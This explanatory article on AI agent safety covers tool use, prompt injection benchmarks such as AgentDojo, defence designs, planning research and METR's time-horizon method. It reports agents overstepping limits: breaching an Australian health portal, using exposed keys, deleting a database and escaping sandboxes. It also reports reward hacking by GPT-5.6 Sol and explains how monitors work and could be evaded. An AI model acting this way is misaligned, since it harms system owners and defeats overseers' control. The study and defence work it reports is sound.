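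Nobody stopped the agent, and nobody knew about the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, about twelve weeks after the event, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Agency staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Albanese complained about the delay to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

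OpenAI had records of the run but didn't examine them for weeks, and Services Australia noticed nothing on its server. If the run was part of an evaluation or training, as the scope of the review suggests, a scorer that only compared the agent's answer with the correct spending figure would have given full marks to an agent that broke in to get it. In training, that score would also have rewarded the break-in.

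### Which properties of a tool matter

The two cases differ in almost every respect that a developer might use to judge whether a tool is safe.

| Property | Replit's agent | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing | Could read, change and delete live records | Had a task that required only reading, but also created a file |
| Reversibility | A rollback restored the data | Nobody can undo the reading of a file |
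| Owner of the system | Replit, which also ran the agent | A foreign government agency |
| Breadth of permission | One database for testing and live use | Internet access, including sites outside OpenAI's control |

Separating tools that read from tools that write is a good first rule, and Replit's read replica depends on it. The Medicare case shows that the rule can fail for a tool that fetches web pages. Such a tool sends requests to someone else's server, and a badly protected server may do more with a request than return a page. Whether the tool can only read therefore depends partly on a server that the agent's developer doesn't control.

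We also can't tell whether an agent's action is reversible from whether it reads or writes data. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, and the customer got the data back. OpenAI's agent changed almost nothing, but Services Australia can't take back what the agent read. If those files had contained patients' records, a backup couldn't have undone the disclosure.

People also need to know that an undo feature exists and be able to operate it themselves. Lemkin nearly didn't use a working one because he relied on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether it existed. Restoring data can itself cause data loss. Replit currently requires customers to type "restore" before restoring a scheduled backup, and it warns that recovering the data the backup replaces requires help from its support staff.

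Who can repair the damage depends on who owns the affected system. Replit controlled the agent, the database and the backups, so it could start separating the databases within days. OpenAI could investigate its agent and notify the Australians, but only Services Australia could fix the portal. The minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to move to a newer government platform.

Permissions would have been easier to narrow for Lemkin's agent than for OpenAI's. Lemkin's agent needed only a test database, so he could have denied it access to the live one without hindering its work. A list of approved websites would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare statistics portal, because anyone drawing up such a list for research on Australian medical spending would have included the portal. The developer would have had to restrict what kinds of request the agent could send there,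 or cut it off from the internet and supply the documents some other way.

### American government sites and the September pause

Two days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found that they had not used SEC accounts or accessed non-public SEC information. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* reports that the agents had also posted some of the SEC's public information elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

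In another case, agents accessed public government data using developer keys, the strings of characters that identify a program to a service. The Los Angeles Times reports that this happened at the Department of Education, but Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* says it was at the Census Bureau and that the agents had found the keys online. Outlook India's version seems more likely because it treats the use of the keys as separate from the incident at the Education Department, where Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found signs of a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. Transluce thought the agent behind that attempt probably came from OpenAI, which said it was still reviewing the findings.

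Permissions don't normally stop an agent that has somebody else's key, because the software checks the key but not who is using it. ITPro describes a similar incident in which a model was asked to look up a company's earnings. It searched for exposed keys, used them without authorisation, still couldn't find the figures, and made some up. The user had no reason to expect that it would use a stranger's credentials.

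Within hours of the disclosure about US sites, news emerged that OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and inference (the running of a trained model) with tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's later account suggests that the cause was a separate incident in September, rather than the government sites. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September, five days before the disclosure.

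The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended the pause after tightening its security and barring internet access. This pause was separate from an earlier one, announced in August, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. To test the new defences, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these problems and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That statement does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

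Those results complicate the case for permissions. Permissions don't depend on the model following an instruction, but they fail when the agent finds a flaw in the software that enforces them. This risk mattered little for a long time, because agents gave up. OpenAI describes earlier models as stopping and returning to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a newer model, built to work on a problem for a long time, often kept trying and looked for ways around it. Permissions are still much better than instructions, but a newer agent that is refused access may look for another way in, as one did at the Medicare portal.

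### Why tool calls are still a good place to intervene

Even so, tool use may be the easiest of the four patterns to supervise. A model can criticise its work or form a plan anywhere in its text, or without writing it down. But it has to make a tool call to affect a database, and each call is a separate event that the harness can record, refuse or hold for a person to decide on.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded a staged monitoring system after the summer's incidents. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security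 violation, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that remains open whether or not a task needs it.

Had this system worked as intended in June, OpenAI could have known about the Medicare access the same day. It might not have prevented it, since the chronology places the breach at around four to five in the morning, Australian time, and 30 minutes is a long time for an agent. Replit's agent claimed to have done its damage in seconds. An alert that arrives afterwards is good enough when somebody can undo the action. For one that nobody can undo, the check has to come before the harness runs the call, even though the agent then has to wait. (How carefully people read such requests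 before approving them is another matter.)

Checks on tool calls work better when each tool does one specific thing. A call to a tool that only deletes tables is easy to recognise and block. But many agents have a shell, a tool that runs whatever commands the model writes, and a single call to it can contain a long program that reads some files, deletes others and contacts a website. The log will record the call, but a supervisor has to understand the program to know what the agent is about to do. Narrow tools are easier to oversee but make agents less useful, which is presumably why developers still give agents shells.

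The log also has to be complete. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

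## Tool use with an attacker: hidden instructions in the AgentDojo tests

Replit's agent and OpenAI's agent went wrong without an attacker, but an attacker can also steer an agent. The attacker needs no password, only a place to write something the agent will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. Prompt injection is text planted there that is meant to pass as an instruction to the agent. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

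### One stream of text

The harness adds each tool result to the context, alongside the user's request. It can label the result as coming from a tool, but the label is text too. Simon Willison, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), writes that everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Developers train models to give the user's words priority over a stranger's. The models mostly do, but the training doesn't guarantee it, just as Lemkin's code freeze didn't guarantee that the agent would obey it.

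Suppose an employee asks an assistant whose only tool reads her inbox to summarise the morning's email. The model calls the tool, and the harness returns twelve messages. One, from a bakery, has a sentence below the price list asking any AI assistant reading it to put the bakery at the top of the summary. The context now contains requests from both the employee and the bakery. The model may report the bakery's request as part of the email's contents, or it may do as the bakery asked.

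Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email would be a poor solution. If a colleague emails to ask for last month's figures, the employee may well want the model to find them and draft a reply. The model has to work out from the text alone which requests she would want it to act on.

A supervisor would have trouble noticing any of this in time. The bakery's message is in the transcript, but it is one tool result among many, and the employee sees only a summary in a slightly odd order.

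### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often agents follow planted instructions. The test consists of four simulated workplaces filled with invented data. Each has its own tools, ordinary tasks for a user to request, and goals for an attacker.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attack goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
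| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A user task might be to count the appointments on a certain day, and an attack goal might be to send a security code to a stranger. The test combines every user task with every attack goal in the same workplace, which gives 629 pairs. For each pair, the harness puts the planted text somewhere the agent has to look to do the user's task. The agent then works without anyone approving its tool calls. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated inbox or bank account for changes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the scorer because text that fools the agent might also fool the scorer.

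They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that did nothing at all would have a perfect record on the last measure, which is why the other two matter. These are some of the results from 2024:

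| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | under 1% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried, so their low scores are not strong evidence that they resist attacks. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, completing almost as many tasks as GPT-4o but carrying out only about a quarter as many attacks.

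The results also depended heavily on the attack. Against GPT-4o, three earlier ways of phrasing the planted text each succeeded in fewer than 6% of cases. In the Slack workplace, the best phrasing succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text the tools returned. One travel goal, to book an expensive hotel and email personal details, never succeeded, because the agent often did only half of it.

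### Scores in 2026

AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Newer models do much better on it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of user tasks with no attack, and that a fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Anthropic published figures for more models in July 2026, in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes them. The figures come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that measured how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts.

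| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models and also the hardest to attack, so the 2024 pattern does not hold among them. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the rate measured for fifteen attempts. Repeated attempts evidently work much better in some situations than in others. Even so, making fifteen attempts raised the attacker's chances more than sixfold, and sending fifteen emails costs almost nothing.

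Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates that result. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't pick their methods at random. According to the same article, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

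These scores are not comparable with AgentDojo's, and often not with one another, most obviously because the number of attempts differs. In an earlier Gray Swan test, an attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those results shouldn't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Anthropic introduced a new prompt-injection benchmark in June 2026, with Sonnet 5. A safer comparison is with Opus 4.8, which scored 5.5% within 15 attempts on the test where Opus 5 scored 2.0%.

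The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models through AgentDojo with the same planted text either in a tool's results or in the description of the tool that the model receives before it starts. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 ranked in a different order depending on where the text was planted. The absolute error from testing only tool results was usually small,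 with a median of 1.4 percentage points. The finding therefore undermines rankings more than most individual scores.

Some tests use a fixed attack text, while others use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text after seeing how the defence responds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on a small Qwen model with various defences. The best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

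Developers also choose different tests. VentureBeat compared the developers' documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic covered four settings, while OpenAI published a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini models. OpenAI has since added results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks succeeded directly through the chat, but more did through tools and outside content.

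### How tools combine

A model that follows planted text can do only as much damage as its tools allow. In the bakery example, the planted text only added a line to a summary because the assistant couldn't do anything else. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, through which the attacker reaches the agent, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

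Other kinds of harm need less. An attacker who wants an agent to send money or delete messages needs only untrusted text and a tool that can make the change. A developer can therefore check every tool against three columns:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted text | A way to send or change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Yes | Yes, because anyone can send an email | No |
| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes, because the request can carry data to the site's owner |
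| Send email | No | No | Yes |
| Manage the calendar | Yes | Yes, through invitations | Yes |

The calendar tool fills all three columns by itself. An inbox fills two, and almost any tool that reaches the outside adds the third. If the employee adds web access so that her assistant can look up a supplier's opening hours, she fills the third column, even though both tools appear only to read. A reviewer who looked at the inbox and the web tool separately would find little wrong with either, so a review has to consider all of an agent's tools together and be repeated whenever someone adds one. Wibowo and Polyzos argue more generally that every component that lets an agent do more also gives an attacker more to exploit.

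Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes the case of Antigravity, Google's programming environment, in which an agent could read web pages and a developer's files and operate a browser. The security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted web page could lead the agent to collect credentials and code, then use the browser to send them to an outside site.

### Defences in the design

Many defences train the model to resist planted text or add a second program to detect it. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

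One way to achieve this is to fix the plan before the agent reads any outside data. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to send the day's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The assistant commits to two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John's address. A planted instruction in the calendar would arrive too late to add a third call or change the address, although it could still alter what the email says. Planning reduces this risk of tool use only when it is done in advance, because an agent that plans step by step lets each result influence its next action.

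AgentDojo includes a simple version of this called a tool filter. The model chooses the tools the task requires before it sees any untrusted data, and the harness disables the rest. With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded only 7.5% of the time. The filter worked because many user tasks only involved reading, while the attacker needed a tool that could write. It can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. For example, an assistant that has to pay a bill needs to be able to send money.

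*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a stricter system in which a separate planner sees only the user's instruction and makes a plan from it, and the harness checks the agent's actions against that plan. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that she wanted a payment but not which account number is right, because it never sees the email. A planner also has to read its tools' descriptions, and one from an untrusted supplier may compromise the plan itself. This makes the results of Sakib and colleagues more worrying for this approach.

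Another design separates the model that reads from the model that acts. Willison proposed it in 2023, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. If the assistant has to write to an address mentioned in an email, the process is as follows:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address.
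2. Ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as `$VAR$`.
3. The privileged model writes a call that sends a message to `$VAR$`, without seeing what the name stands for.
4. The software inserts the address when it runs the call.

Planted text can't give the privileged model new instructions this way, but it can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address or draft a reply that discloses something the employee never meant to share. Restricting the quarantined model's answers limits the damage. If it may only state whether a file is an invoice, the worst outcome is that a malicious file is misclassified. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a compromise in which an exploring agent passes short hints to the agent that acts. A developer can trade security for usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain, but the design offers no formal guarantee.

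CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further and tracks where data came from. The model first turns the user's request into a small program. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' schedule example, the program's three lines read today's calendar, have a language model tidy up the entries, and email the result to John.

The program shows that the body of the email comes from the calendar and the address comes from the user. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses these paths to limit how untrusted data can affect what the agent does. A related system, FIDES, labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. With such labels, a harness could let the schedule go to John but refuse to send it to an address that came from a stranger's email. This blocks the dangerous combination within a single tool call, so the employee can keep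 all her tools. However, a planted calendar entry can still change the text of the email John reads.

### What the defences cost

AgentDojo's first tests of defences on GPT-4o show that some cost a great many completed tasks and others cost none:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 67.3% | 27.8% |
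| A detector that stops the agent when it suspects planted text | 21.1% | about 8% |
| Tool filter | 56.3% | 7.5% |

The detector and the filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with the filter because the detector raised too many false alarms. Newer detectors can have the same problem. In *AutoDojo*'s test of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a detector called PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but the share of tasks that the model completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Few offices would accept that loss to stop an attack that had succeeded less than 10% of the time without the detector.

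Some defences also slow the agent down. *CausalArmor* (2026) found that systems which check every step are secure but slow, and that they still fail some tasks because they remove harmless text. Its own method runs the slow check only when a piece of untrusted text seems to be driving the agent's next action. In defences that track untrusted data, anything computed from that data normally becomes untrusted too, so on a long task the label can spread until the harness blocks actions that the user wanted.

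Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how designs that fix the plan or separate the models make agents less useful, but they do not measure the effect. They expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because the choice of steps rarely depends on what a message contains. An assistant that organises files may lose more if each command depends on the previous result. An agent that queries a database can no longer look at the results and decide whether they answer the question.

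Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves more open. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. On banking tasks with Gemini-2.5-Flash, its attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the request specified everything. The groups are small, but the same order appeared in the other workplaces and with several defences. An open request gives the harness less of a plan to enforce, so defences that depend on planning in advance are weakest on the tasks where attacks succeed most often.

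## Planning: how METR measured the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish

In June 2026 METR, one of the two research organisations that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could finish on its own, judged by the time the task would take a skilled person. It arrived at three estimates, ranging from about 11 hours to over 270, but did not endorse any of them. An agent that attempts an 11-hour task has to plan, because nobody can specify every step of such a task in advance.

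### Writing a plan and choosing the next step

An agent can write its whole plan before it does anything. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 4, Planning*, Ng gives the example of a request to draw a girl in the same pose as a boy in a picture. The model writes a single string containing two tool calls. One detects the boy's pose and saves it as `temp1`, and the other draws a girl from `temp1`. Software then runs both in order. Fixing the plan in advance gives some protection against planted instructions, but it also means the agent won't change the plan if the picture turns out to show two boys.

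Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had the model decide on each step after seeing the result of the last one. At step t the model has a context c_t and would normally pick an action from a fixed set A, such as searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges the set to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L contains everything the model could write. Yao and colleagues call a choice from L a thought. It has no effect on the outside world and returns no result. It only joins the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), and the model reads it before choosing what to do next. In a thought, the model can divide the goal into parts, note its progress, or change course after a useless search.

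A Google model using ReAct was right 60.9% of the time on a fact-checking test, compared with 56.3% when it reasoned without looking anything up. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse, with 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs to see why they had succeeded or failed. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without lookups and none of ReAct's. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions.

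*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces some of ReAct's early success on household tasks, such as those in AlfWorld, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. This weakens the evidence from 2022 more than it weakens the case for ReAct's loop, which METR still uses for its tests.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes how an agent that picks whatever looks best at each step makes early commitments it can't undo. The room-booking assistant might send invitations for two o'clock because a room is free then, and only afterwards find that two of the six people are busy. Looking even one step ahead avoids some failures that no purely step-by-step strategy can avoid.

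An agent can also write a plan first and revise it when a step fails, as Ng's research agent did when it switched from web search to Wikipedia during a demonstration. The agent had used web search every time Ng tried it in private, so he had not seen what it would do when the search failed. He found planning hard to predict but expected it to improve quickly.

### The dispute over whether models can plan

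Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, doubted that the models were planning at all. A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has effects, and preconditions that must hold before it can happen. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it and the goal holds at the end, so a program can check any plan without human judgment.

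Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built a test, *PlanBench*, from such problems. In Blocksworld, one of its settings, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of 600 problems, or 34.3%. When an unexpected event disrupted a plan halfway through, GPT-4 found a valid new plan 48.1% of the time.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) put the average success rate across several settings at only about 12%. Their best evidence was that GPT-4's score on Blocksworld fell from 34.3% to 4.3% when they replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading words. The problems were otherwise identical, and the change would not have affected an ordinary planning program. They concluded that the models were retrieving plans similar to ones in their training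 data. They still thought the models could be useful for generating candidate plans, which reliable outside programs would check and send back with criticism.

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, made this position harder to defend. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) describes o1 as surprisingly effective but not robust, because its performance degraded quickly as plans got longer.

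In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight settings, gave the models no tools, and used a program to check every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each task. The study's results now include a 2026 model.

| Model or program | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with names scrambled |
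|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the scrambled names, which could have helped it. But it never recognised four of the eight settings and failed only seven tasks across those four, so recall can't explain much of its success there. The old objection no longer holds for the strongest models, although they use far more computing power than the planning programs, which solve some of the tasks in seconds on a single processor.

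Other results from 2026 look much worse for the models. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box, and found that the performance of reasoning models, including GPT-5, declined once a solution took more than 25 moves. Yet in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Counting probably explains the difference. Monti and colleagues accepted only the exact sequence of moves and suggest that models miscounted the corridor's length, so their test may depend more on counting squares in a line of text than on planning.

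*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is more like office work. It asked agents to plan trips lasting several days and to fill shopping carts, using tools to look up timetables, prices and opening hours. GPT-5.2 came first, getting 44.6% of cases entirely right with its reasoning set to maximum and 4.5% with reasoning turned off. On the trips, it scored 88.5% on checks of whether the plan was feasible, but only 35.0% of its plans passed every check, as one overlap in the schedule is enough to spoil a trip. The agents often missed things the user had not mentioned, such as an attraction being closed that day, and were poor at revising earlier choices. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5.2 was a leading model at the time.

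Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible reason for such uneven results. They put 1,040 questions about planning problems to open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and found that two separate abilities explained the answers best. One is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is judging whether a goal is still reachable and what every route to it must pass through. In their formula, the probability of a right answer is

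p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where each θ is the model's level in one ability, each b is how much of that ability the question demands, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the judgement of single actions but hardly improved the judgement of reachability. Nobody has shown the same for the largest models. If it holds for them too, an agent could take a long series of sensible steps into a dead end.

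### Errors on a long task

Small risks add up over many steps, as with Lemkin's warnings. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p and one failure ruins the whole task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so 90% of the time.

Solving pᴴ = s for H gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate s:

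H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 693 steps. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this that slow progress on short tests need not mean slow progress overall.

The formula leaves out repair. If an agent makes an error on a share ε of its steps but notices and fixes a share c of those errors, the probability of success becomes

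(1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ.

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. To repair an error, an agent needs some sign that a step went wrong, such as a failing test, and a way to undo the step. A coding agent usually has both, but an agent that emails the wrong customer may not be able to detect the mistake or undo it.

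Real steps also aren't independent. An agent that misreads the task at the start may do the next 50 steps competently and still fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* later shows that models' accuracy changes over a long task. So pⁿ shows why small differences in reliability matter, but it can't predict how a particular agent will do. That requires testing the agent on long tasks.

### How METR computes a time horizon

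A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation arrives at one:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals to do most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
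3. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text.
4. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag attempts that may have cheated, and several people review the flagged ones before METR settles the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each length of task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

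The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time t,

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t)),

where a raises or lowers the whole curve and b determines how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. P(t) is 50% where a = b log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b).

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, and how long agents run unattended in practice is a separate measurement. By a long task, METR means work like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The professionals METR times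 start each task without background knowledge, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

METR (2026) moved to its current set of tasks in January and re-estimated the length of task that 14 models can finish. The new estimates mostly fell within the uncertainty of the old ones, which suggests that the choice of tasks had not distorted the results much.

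Horizons also give a way to test the pⁿ formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of fatal error for every minute a person would need. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a factor of ten.

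Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that METR's curve can't show this, because it compares different tasks, not different moments in the same task. METR's own data give the objection some support. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Much of a 50% success rate can therefore reflect which tasks METR included, rather than an even chance of failure on each one. So an office may learn more from a trial run on its own kind of work than from the average.

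### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its report of 26 June, METR (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

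METR's estimate depends almost entirely on what it does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

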